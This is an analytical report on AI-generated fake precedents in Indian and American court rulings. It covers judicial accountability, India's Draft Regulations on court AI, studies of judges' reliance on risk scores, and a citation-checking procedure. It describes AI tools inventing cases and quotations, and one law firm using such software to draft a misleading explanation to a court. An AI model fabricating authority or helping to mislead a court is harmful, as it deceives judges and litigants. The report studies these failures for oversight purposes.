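The Supreme Court of India observed that courts implicitly trust lawyers when they cite precedents, and that verifying every citation would be a hardship. This explains well how a judge can miss an invented precedent cited by a lawyer. It doesn't fit this case if the bank is right, because then no lawyer had vouched for the list.

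### American orders that nobody had properly checked

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors. They explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who made the letters public that October.

Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities suit against CorMedix, a drug company. The company's lawyers told him that his opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and misreported the outcomes of three cases. He withdrew the opinion promptly, but lawyers in another securities suit had already cited it as authority. Neals told Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against both his chambers' policy and the law school's, and that the draft went out before the usual review. He then put his chambers' policy, which had been verbal, in writing.

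Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and relied on declarations that were not in the record. Wingate replaced the order and at first described the errors as clerical. In his letter to Grassley, he said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had published an early draft before the normal review. His chambers now has a second clerk review each draft and attaches a printout of every case it cites.

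Both judges had a review procedure, but the drafts bypassed it. Neither letter suggests that a judge studied the AI's output and found it convincing. This isn't very reassuring, since an order goes out in the judge's name and the parties are entitled to assume the judge has read it.

In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that do not exist. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted, so an AI error can become a court's ruling even when the court does not use AI.

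| Case | Source of the false material | Why it got through | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gummadi Usha Rani* | The judge's AI tool | She believed it was genuine | The losing defendants |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | The tribunal's own research, according to the bank | Unknown; the appellate tribunal repeated it | The losing director's lawyer |
| Neals | An intern using ChatGPT | The draft went out before review | The losing company's lawyers |
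| Wingate | A clerk using Perplexity | The draft went out before review | The state's lawyers, who had lost |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | The winning lawyer's draft order | The judge signed it | The losing wife |

The last column contains no clerk, colleague or appeal judge. This may be partly because invented cases that a clerk catches before the judge signs don't become public. But it also means that the known cases came to light because a losing party had the will and the legal help to check. The defendants in Vijayawada had a lawyer who did so. Many litigants in the district courts have nobody to do this, and an invented precedent in their cases will probably remain in the judgment.

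Extra layers of review help less when reviewers rely on each other. If two reviewers each catch 80% of invented cases and work independently, 20% of 20%, or 4%, get past both. If the second reviewer doesn't check because they assume the first has, 20% get past. In an English example described in the Supreme Court's judgment, a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons accepted an invented quotation from a statute, and the supervising partners missed it. When the High Court in London asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation written with help from the same software that had produced the quotation.

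Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of AI hallucinations in court cases around the world. It held more than 1,247 cases by early 2026, according to Law and Other Things. New cases rose from about two a week before spring 2025 to two or three a day by late 2025. Better detection and more publicity presumably explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it.

### The rule that even an iota is too much

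The Supreme Court of India ruled in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". A higher court must set it aside if any such material entered the decision-making process, whether it bore on the result directly or indirectly. The court didn't mention *Gummadi Usha Rani*, but under its ruling courts can no longer apply Tilhari's test.

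The Court compares invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands of people. A reader can often set aside a false citation and check whether the rest of the reasoning still supports the result, as Tilhari did, although the comparison to a poison implies that even one false citation condemns the whole judgment.

The law on bias provides a better argument for a strict rule. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside decrees of the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. Influence is hard to prove, and an inquiry into it would damage trust in the courts. Both points also apply to an invented precedent. An appeal court cannot know whether the judge would have decided differently without it, and the loser has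 good reason to feel that no one took the case seriously.

The analogy is imperfect, because a shareholding could affect everything the judge does in a case, whereas an invented citation usually supports one identifiable point. The analogy is much stronger when the judge has discretion. If a judge refuses bail after reading five precedents, one of them invented, no appeal court can work out what the judge would have done with only the four real ones.

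The table applies both approaches to some real and hypothetical orders.

| Order | "Even an iota" | "Was it right anyway?" |
|---|---|---|
| *Gummadi Usha Rani*: correct law, four invented cases | Set aside | Stands |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh*: six faulty authorities, but a contract clause also supports the result | Set aside | The higher court must decide whether the clause is enough |
| Bail refused on five precedents, one invented | Set aside | Hard to say, because the judge had discretion |
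| A party cites an invented case and the judge rejects it | Unclear | Stands |
| Manas's bail refusal: genuine precedents, but the AI summary left out that he went to the police | Outside the rule | Open to correction if the omission mattered |

The last two rows show how much the wording leaves open. An invented case that a judge discusses and rejects has arguably entered the decision-making process. The Court can hardly have meant to void such decisions, because a party who expected to lose could then escape the result by planting an invented case. A sensible court would read the rule as covering only material the judge relied on.

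The rule also covers only false precedents, since the Court limited it to material presented "as if it were a court precedent". Wingate's order relied on declarations that were not in the record, which seems at least as bad as a false citation, but the Indian rule would not automatically void an order for that. In *The Supreme Court Just Caught AI Faking Precedents*, Noor thinks the harder problem is what the Court cannot catch. Manas's case is an example, since a summary can contain nothing fake and still have a damaging omission.

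The Court's language is about AI-generated material, but people misdescribe cases too. A Law and Other Things piece warning about phantom precedents says the Supreme Court of India held in *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. v. Deepak S/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026) that lawyers who cite fabricated cases commit professional misconduct. The order contains no such holding. It calls fake citations a rampant menace, urges everyone to be careful and, as an indulgence, deletes the Bombay High Court's criticism of a litigant. If a judge relied on the blog's version, the judgment would rest on a holding that does not exist, and the outcome should not depend on whether a student or a chatbot made it up.

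Courts do not void judgments for every false statement in them. Tilhari gives the wrong number for the application that the trial judge dismissed, and nobody would reopen the case over that. An invented precedent is more serious because it is presented as a reason for the decision. That suggests courts should consider what role the false statement played, but under the iota rule they must ignore that role.

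"No decision in the eyes of the law" might also mean more than the Court intended. In *Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan* (1954), the Supreme Court held that a decree from a court without jurisdiction is a nullity, which a party can challenge even when it is being enforced. If an invented precedent also makes a judgment a nullity, a debtor could resist a ten-year-old judgment after finding one invented citation in it. But the July ruling also requires such decisions to be "set aside", which suggests that they stand until a higher court acts. The Court should confirm this reading before a litigant relies on the other.

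### What the rule costs, and whom it deters

When a judgment is set aside, the parties bear almost all the burden. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court's order came 673 days after the tribunal's, and the bank, whose lawyers had apparently done nothing wrong, had to start again before the tribunal. The Court restored the application, froze the parties' positions and asked the tribunal to decide within two weeks if possible. It took no view on the merits, although both sides had argued them.

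The harm could be greater in a criminal case. DW reports that hundreds of thousands of people are in Indian jails awaiting trial. If a judge grants one of them bail in an order that contains an invented precedent, the strict rule requires a higher court to set the order aside. The prisoner might then return to jail because of an error in the judge's research. The higher court could avoid this by leaving the prisoner free until a rehearing, much as the Supreme Court preserved the status quo between Essel and the bank.

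Indian courts also have less freedom than American ones to correct their own judgments. Neals withdrew his opinion himself, but an Indian criminal court that has signed a final judgment may usually correct only clerical and arithmetical errors. A judge who later discovers an invented case therefore has to leave it to an appeal court.

For the parties' sake, one might accept these costs if the rule made judges more careful. It probably will, because a judge whose orders the Supreme Court describes as no decision at all has a strong reason to look up the next citation. But the rule also gives judges a reason to hide their use of AI. The chance that an invented precedent embarrasses a judge is roughly:

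risk = share of AI answers with an invented case × share the judge misses × chance that someone else notices

Suppose that 10% of a tool's answers contain an invented case and that a judge who checks misses one in twenty of those cases. Suppose also that someone notices half of the remaining errors if the judge discloses AI use, because the losing side then looks up every citation, but only 5% if the judge does not disclose it. These made-up numbers illustrate the incentives.

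| | Discloses AI use | Hides AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Does not check | 5% | 0.5% |
| Checks | 0.25% | 0.025% |

Checking reduces the risk of reversal by a factor of 20, so the threat of reversal does encourage it. But hiding takes no time and still reduces the risk by a factor of 10, which will tempt a judge with thousands of cases. Law and Other Things cites a study of more than 1,700 district courts in which the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge a year, and calculates that this leaves 14 to 17 minutes per case on a hearing day.

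The rule also gives lawyers an incentive to keep quiet about invented cases, even though professional duty should make them speak up. Suppose a lawyer spots an invented case in the other side's submissions. If she tells the judge, the hearing goes ahead without it. If she says nothing and the judge relies on it, she can win on the merits or, if she loses, have the judgment set aside. An appeal court could remove this incentive by refusing to help a party who knew about the false citation and kept quiet.

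Tilhari's approach avoids most of these problems, but a careless judge faces no consequence as long as the result happens to be defensible, and the litigant receives the appeal court's reasons instead of the trial judge's. The appeal court is also asked to approve a result while knowing that the reasons given for it were partly fictional, which makes it easy to find other reasons for the same result.

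A presumption against the order would work better than either rule. The higher court would set the order aside unless the law clearly permitted only one result, and would then decide the case itself where possible instead of sending it back. The trial judge's order in *Gummadi Usha Rani* might survive because genuine authority supports it, but a bail refusal almost never would. The judge would still have to answer for the lapse in both cases. Whether other countries should copy the stricter Indian rule depends partly on how quickly their appeal courts work.

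### Consequences for lawyers and judges

The Supreme Court of India softened its language about judges between February and July. Its February order described a trial court's reliance on invented judgments as misconduct. In July, it applied that word to advocates who cite unverified cases, but called a judge's reliance on them "a serious lapse".

In its July judgment, the Court adds that declarations are not enough without consequences. It directs the Bar Council to form a committee and set disciplinary rules for lawyers, but gives no similar direction about judges or tribunal members. This gap is strange because, on the evidence before the Court, the tribunal had found the precedents by itself.

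Lawyers' responsibility is fairly clear. Choudhury's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* reports that the Bar Council has told Parliament that advocates must verify all AI-generated research and cannot blame the technology. Some still try to shift the blame. In October 2026, the Supreme Court found apparently AI-generated judgments in a compilation filed for the appellants and called this an "undesirable incident", according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026). Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* reports that the advocate tried to hold the clients responsible while claiming not to know what the compilation contained.

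The consequences for a judge depend on the court. Tilhari accepted the Vijayawada judge's explanation and took no further action. Oneindia's *Karnataka High Court Reviews Trial Court's Alleged Use of Non-Existent Judgments* describes a challenge to a trial court's November 2024 order in a commercial dispute. In March 2025 the Karnataka High Court concluded that the trial judge had cited two decisions that did not exist, and called for further inquiry and appropriate action. In Kerala, a district judge who fails to verify AI results can face disciplinary proceedings under the state's civil service rules, according to Law and Other Things.

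Regulation 8(1) of the Draft Regulations would make the principle uniform. An officer who makes a decision with AI's help would be "exclusively" accountable for it, and could not excuse a palpably wrong decision by blaming the tool's output, its opacity or a hallucination. But the draft prescribes no penalty. A litigant usually cannot sue for damages either, because the Judges (Protection) Act of 1985 shields judges from civil and criminal proceedings over what they do in their judicial role. In practice, accountability mostly means that the High Court can discipline a district judge if it chooses to.

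### How the parties find out

None of this helps a litigant who never learns that AI was used. Regulation 43 requires the court to tell the parties about any permitted use, including legal research, but only where the tool "materially" assists, so the court decides whether its own use was important enough to mention. A judge who read five AI-suggested precedents and cited none of them could honestly think there was nothing to disclose.

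Parties have a heavier duty. They must file a signed declaration whenever they use AI to prepare a document, pleading or piece of evidence. The court may then ask which system they used, how much it contributed and how they verified the result. Parties have no equivalent right to question the court. A good reform would let them ask the same three questions about any AI output the judge relied on, and would require an answer before the deadline to appeal.

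The draft refers to two annexures containing standard forms for both kinds of declaration, but its table of contents lists neither annexure. It also has a second disclosure rule, oddly placed in the definition of generative AI, which forbids anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified through a central mechanism. Under this rule, a lawyer who used a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a petition might have to send the petition for central verification.

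Choudhury reports that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association wants the Court to drop mandatory disclosure of AI use by lawyers. The request has some merit, though it looks self-serving after the October incident. If nearly every lawyer uses AI for something, nearly every petition will carry the same declaration and judges will stop reading it. A certificate that the lawyer has opened every cited judgment would be more informative, and it would apply equally to a junior who invented a case without any software.

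Courts also need a way to report and share errors in their AI tools. Under regulation 39, each High Court's AI Secretariat must keep an AI Incident Database recording the type, cause and consequences of every incident and what the court did about it. The Secretariat must share the lessons with the other High Courts and the Apex Body. An officer who supervises a court tool must immediately report any error that could have legal consequences.

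That duty applies only to a "Court AI Tool". If a judge gets an invented case from a chatbot on a phone, the event is probably still an AI incident that belongs in the database, but nobody has a clear duty to report it. The regulation does not require anyone to tell the affected litigants either. If a High Court finds in June that its translation software has been dropping negatives since January, it must inform the other 24 High Courts, but not the people whose evidence the software mistranslated. The Secretariat should have to trace every case in which the court used the faulty version and write to the parties.

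### Complaints limited to prohibited uses

A litigant who does find out may complain under regulation 52, but only about harm from a prohibited use of AI. Most of the errors described in this report come from permitted uses, such as research, translation and summaries.

The defendants in *Gummadi Usha Rani* could perhaps overcome this. Regulation 20(1)(b) prohibits any finding of law that rests solely on AI-generated information. The trial judge's order fits that description if she took her legal principles only from the tool's invented cases, but not if she already knew the law and added the citations for support, so the complaint would depend on what was in her mind.

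Manas has a weaker case because the summary that left out his visit to the police came from a permitted tool, and the officer who checked it took reasonable care. Even if Manas learned about the summary and obtained a copy, regulation 52 would not help him. He would have to rely on regulation 53, which preserves existing legal remedies, and make a fresh bail application to the High Court.

A complaint also goes to the court that used the AI system. In a small district court, the judge who relied on the tool could be the one who decides whether doing so caused harm. The draft does not require another judge to hear the complaint, although the ordinary rule against judging one's own cause should require it.

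Other provisions are wider but weaker. The Apex Body hears grievances about any use of AI, but can only recommend action. A High Court may write its own procedures for grievances "arising from the use of AI", which is not limited to prohibited uses. The simplest fix would be to use that phrase in regulation 52 as well, and let a litigant complain about any material error in an AI output that a court relied on.

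### Blaming a judge for the court's own tool

The Vijayawada judge seems to have chosen the AI tool herself. Fault is harder to assign when a court approves a tool, trains a judge to use it, perhaps makes it compulsory, and then holds only the judge accountable for the result.

The draft makes this worse because judges could be held accountable for errors in work they were not required to check. If summarising counts as administrative work, the rules would allow a judge to rely on a certified tool's summary without checking it, but the judge could still be solely accountable under regulation 8(1) if the summary is wrong.

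Accountability is difficult to assign partly because it has two meanings. The first is that a judge should always have to give reasons for a decision, and a higher court should be able to correct it. Otherwise, someone who was jailed would have to dispute the reasons with a software company. The second is blame, which should depend on what the judge could reasonably have discovered. For example, no court would discipline a judge for relying on a misprint in the official law reports.

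By this standard, a judge deserves some blame for citing a case that doesn't exist, even if the court supplied the tool. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, the danger is now well known, and the judge has to read a precedent anyway before relying on it. A judge who has had no training deserves less blame. If a transcript drops a "not", the officer who certified it is mainly at fault. If a summary omits something that a judge could find only by reading all 180 pages, much of the responsibility belongs to the committee that approved the summarising tool without measuring how often it leaves things out, and to a system that gives a judge a quarter of an hour per case.

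The draft also describes an AI supplier as accountable for its system's performance, and contracts must divide liability between the supplier and the court. But the committee that approves a tool answers to nobody in particular. The regulations should name the committee's chair as responsible for the approval, just as they name the judge as responsible for the decision.

Sole blame would also undermine the incident database, because regulation 39 relies on immediate reports from the supervising officer, who may have the most to lose from reporting. American aviation dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A High Court could make a similar promise to a judge who reports an AI error before anyone else finds it. That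 would have given the judge in Vijayawada a reason to look up her four cases in August, when she could still have corrected the order herself, instead of in September, when the High Court asked.

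## What studies show about judges given automated advice

Judges can report only the AI errors they notice, and India's rules are based on the assumption that they will notice most of them. Most studies of how judges treat automated advice have used risk scores, which the Draft Regulations would ban. The best evidence therefore concerns a kind of tool that Indian judges may never use.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

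The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest there, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a short hearing and either releases the person on a signed promise to return or sets cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the commissioner received a printout from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment only if the number ended in an even digit. The tool uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risks of a missed court date and of a new crime from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violence. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner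 may ignore. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The table draws on their counts.

| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
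| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The commissioners agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, presumably because they saw much the same criminal record. Most of the agreement was therefore not deference to the tool. Showing them the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, though the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. Showing it also changed who had to pay, but the number of people who had to pay hardly changed.

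Did the commissioners make fewer mistakes? They could go wrong by releasing someone who then committed a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signed promise. Randomisation gets round this. The two groups are alike, so each should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released. If commissioners release more of those people in one group, they must be demanding cash needlessly from fewer of them. That gives:

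change in mistakes = change in share released who offended − change in share released who behaved

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, commissioners without the recommendation released 211 people who went on to offend and 494 who did not. With it, they released 202 who offended and 503 who did not. As shares of each group, the first fell by 1.1 points and the second rose by 0.7, so mistakes fell by about 1.7 points. The margin of error for that change is roughly 7 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined method, also found no significant change. The trial rules out a dramatic effect on accuracy, but it could have missed a modest improvement or harm.

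The commissioners seem to have been right not to follow the tool more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the tool alone would have required cash unnecessarily in more cases than the commissioners did, as would Llama 3, a language model given the same facts. However, they did not find that commissioners who saw the tool's recommendation were good at recognizing when it was wrong.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which found the same pattern. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signed promise when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Yet across all arrested people, the share who committed a new crime was almost the same in both groups, at 28% and 27%.

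Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why crime rates stayed flat. The tool predicted behaviour poorly, and bail made little difference, since only about 5% of people would have behaved differently depending on the commissioner's order. Either reason would keep the rates flat no matter how carefully commissioners treated the advice, so the flat rates are weak evidence that commissioners were catching the tool's errors.

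### Overriding a tool well

How often judges follow a tool says little about how well they oversee it. Suppose a tool chooses between bail and jail and is right in 80% of cases, and two judges each override it in 20%. The first judge overrides it only when it is wrong, and so decides every case correctly. The second picks cases to override at random, and is right in:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases

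The second judge would have done better by always obeying the tool.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in one US city. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

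There were only 62 judges, so that 10% is about six people, but the differences between the groups make sense. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that the better judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. So a right to override helps only if the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks.

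In Virginia, many of the judges' overrides of risk-score recommendations had nothing to do with catching errors. The state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison with nearly identical offenders who scored just above the cutoff. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to incarcerate those just below the cutoff and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people it covered, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

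Judges and risk scores disagree partly over youth. Young offenders reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed the score. The judges departed from it because they cared about blame as well as risk, not because they were correcting its prediction.

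Judges also departed from the tool's advice in ways that are harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. In the 2024 published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

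### Advice as protection from blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it makes a decision safer for them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky bail judges, who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), describing the research for the Minneapolis Fed in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges had apparently learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges would face for certain decisions.

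Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge who releases someone who reoffends can face a public outcry, whereas hardly anyone hears about a person who stayed in prison unnecessarily. A judge can cite a low risk score to defend a lenient sentence. This might explain why sex offenders' sentences became shorter overall after Virginia introduced a score for them, even though that score could only authorise longer sentences.

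Re-election pressure can push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to their usual behaviour afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed.

Indian judges do not face elections, but they worry about blame. In 2022 Chandrachud, then Chief Justice, said district judges were reluctant to grant bail because they feared being targeted for it. Regulation 8(1) would make judges solely accountable, but a judge who departed from a court-approved tool and turned out to be wrong would probably still look worse than one who followed it.

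### The dispute over human oversight

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that automated advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They cite frequent overrides and the declining use of scores in Virginia. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, people with advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone.

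This is broadly fair for risk scores, although the review makes the Wisconsin commissioners look slightly more independent than they were. It says that commissioners who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is how often decisions matched the recommendation when commissioners had not seen it. The review also leaves out Albright's study, which is among the clearest evidence that a recommendation can sway a judge. The review acknowledges that its literature search was not exhaustive and that nearly all of the good studies cover a few tools in the United States.

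In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty tools by creating a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to whoever signs off.

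Green's claim is compatible with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion, though it sounds like the opposite, because judges who ignore a tool and judges who obey it both fail to oversee it. Angelova and colleagues' results support Green, since most of the judges they studied overrode the algorithm badly. The Wisconsin results count against the broadest version of his claim, because the commissioners made better decisions than the tool would have made alone.

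Green's practical proposal is more convincing. Before an agency such as a court adopts an algorithm, he would require it to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The impact assessment in India's Draft Regulations need not show that reviewers catch mistakes, and regulation 16 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to refuse the tool.

Older research on judges raises further concerns, including anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a 2006 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Although the participants knew the dice had nothing to do with the case, those who rolled a high number chose sentences of nearly eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled a low one.

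The review also cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues that comes closer to the problem with AI summaries. In Maryland, about a tenth of the worksheets used to work out recommended sentences contained calculation errors. Judges' sentences moved with the mistaken figures for drug and violent offences but not for property offences, perhaps because judges see so many property cases that they already know the usual sentence. The worksheets looked official and someone else had prepared them, but a judge could have checked the sums.

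Judges can defer to people as well as to machines and paperwork. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from the 1970s in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### Whether the findings carry over to research tools

Judges probably rely more on research tools, summaries and drafts than on risk scores. A bail judge can form a view from the file and then look at the score. If the two conflict, the judge knows the decision needs more thought. Research comes earlier, because it supplies the material from which the judge forms a view. The judge in Manas's case who reads five genuine precedents, four of them refusing bail, has no earlier opinion about the case law to compare them with.

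Judges also have fewer reasons to disagree with a research tool's results. Many of the overrides in Virginia came from mercy towards young defendants, and judges have no similar motive to doubt a list of precedents. Virginia put the risk score into its guidelines whether or not judges wanted it, but a judge who uses a research tool has chosen to ask for help. Judges often do this because they are short of time or don't know the answer, which makes mistakes harder to spot.

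A judge can look up a citation but not whether a risk score of 5 is correct, so a careful judge might catch more invented precedents than bad scores. But as Williams notes, a judge cannot detect omissions by reviewing the output alone.

A draft order also recommends a result, and Albright's findings suggest that a recommendation alone could sway a judge in a close case. Studies of risk scores therefore probably understate how much judges will rely on generative tools, though this inference needs testing.

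### Experiments with language models

Some of the relevant experiments have used law students. Posner and Saran cite one, published in 2025 by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, in which AI tools raised upper-level students' productivity by about 30% to more than 100% on tasks such as drafting letters and analysing complaints. Students were randomly assigned to work with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a legal research tool that retrieves real sources, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. But some of o1-preview's hallucinations remained in the work students handed in, while work done with the research tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

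This result is encouraging for tools with good search, but it also shows that educated users let some errors through. It does not give the share of errors users caught, which would require counting the errors in the tools' output as well as those in the work users handed in. Students with a few set tasks also have more time for each one than a judge with a full caseload, though they have less experience.

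In a smaller experiment, *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 Chinese readers without legal training an AI system that maps a court judgment and links each explanation to the original passage. The readers finished faster than with an ordinary PDF and found the work easier. They also felt that they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a real improvement, and judges are far better at reading judgments. But if judges also feel better informed than they are, asking them will not show whether a summary helped.

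Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that the fluency of generative tools encourages lawyers and judges to defer to them. This is plausible, but the argument rests on theory and on incidents from court cases. In one incident, Gultekin-Várkonyi credits Judge Neals with detecting the errors in his own opinion, but the losing company's lawyers had pointed them out to him, so the incident is weaker support for human oversight than it appears.

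Williams explains that knowing whether people rely on a tool appropriately requires measuring how often they accept its correct output and how often they catch its errors. Researchers have measured both for decades in pilots and doctors. In law, they have measured how often particular tools fail but have not accumulated much evidence on how often users notice the failures.

### How many judges use AI

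Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, asked a random sample of 502 US federal judges about their use of AI in late 2025, and 112 answered. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). A third let their staff use AI (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026).

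Although the survey sampled judges at random, they chose whether to reply. The true share of the sample that had used AI would be about 13% if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used it, and about 91% if all of them had. The real figure is surely between these extremes. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, and judges who use it quietly may have been less willing.

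Legal research was the most common use. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that it was the main use for 30% of the judges who use AI, which would be less than a fifth of all respondents. Williams appears to treat the 30% as a share of all respondents. Another 15.5% used AI mostly to review documents, and fewer than 5% to inform or make decisions.

A judge who uses AI to find precedents and then relies on them to decide the case has used AI to inform the decision, but the gap between 30% and 5% suggests that few of these judges described it that way. If judges in India think of research in the same way, the Draft Regulations' duty to disclose AI that "materially" assists will produce few disclosures.

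### How far American evidence applies to India

The American results come from courts under different pressures from India's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. An Indian judge with thousands of pending cases has less time to form an independent view, which suggests that judges in India would rely on the advice more. But an Indian judge whom the Supreme Court has already warned about invented precedents may check citations more carefully than the American judges and students in these studies did.

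Findings about judges in one country do not always hold in another. Elliott Ash and colleagues examined 5 million Indian criminal cases to see whether judges favoured defendants of their own religion or gender. Their estimates of this bias were close to zero, and much smaller than most earlier studies in other countries would suggest, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study among those that found such bias. Indian judges may not treat AI as judges in Wisconsin or Virginia treated risk scores.

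A High Court could test the effect of AI summaries at little expense by copying the Wisconsin design. Its registry already numbers every case, so the court could give judges a summary only in even-numbered bail applications. A lawyer who did not know which cases had summaries would read each file and mark the most important facts, such as a voluntary visit to the police. The court could then compare how often judges addressed those facts in their orders, and how long they took, with and without summaries.

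If judges normally deal with the key facts in 90% of orders, the court would need about 700 applications in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 85%. The lawyer's reading would be the main expense. The trial would measure whether judges notice what a summary leaves out, which none of the risk-score studies could do.

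## Checking AI research before relying on it

Until a court runs that trial, each judge has to decide how much of an AI research note to check. The Draft Regulations require "reasonable care" but list no steps, although a usable procedure would fit on one page. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) objects that the regulations set no procedure for verifying legal research and make nobody responsible for spotting overruled cases.

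### Five checks for each authority

A judge or clerk can ask five questions about each authority, starting with the quickest. An authority that fails any question should not go into the order, so the judge or clerk can skip the rest.

1. **Does the judgment exist?** Look up the citation in an official source, such as the Supreme Court's free online law reports, or in a commercial database. If nothing comes up, search for the parties' names in case the citation has a wrong digit. Don't ask the chatbot whether the case is real, because it can invent the confirmation too.
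2. **Do the name and citation match?** Compare the parties, court, year and judges with those in the research note. One citation in the *Pooja Ramesh Singh* insolvency order belonged to a different case.
3. **Does the quoted paragraph appear in it?** Search the judgment for six or seven distinctive words from the quotation. Paragraph numbers can differ between law reports, so a wrong number proves little. Two of the six authorities in the insolvency order had correct citations, and only this check would have exposed them.
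4. **Does it support the proposition?** Read the passage and enough of what surrounds it to tell whether the words are the court's ruling, a lawyer's argument or a dissent. Then compare the facts with those of the present case.
5. **Is it still good law, and does it bind this court?** Look for later judgments that cite it, especially from a higher court or a larger bench. Check that the statute it interprets is still in force.

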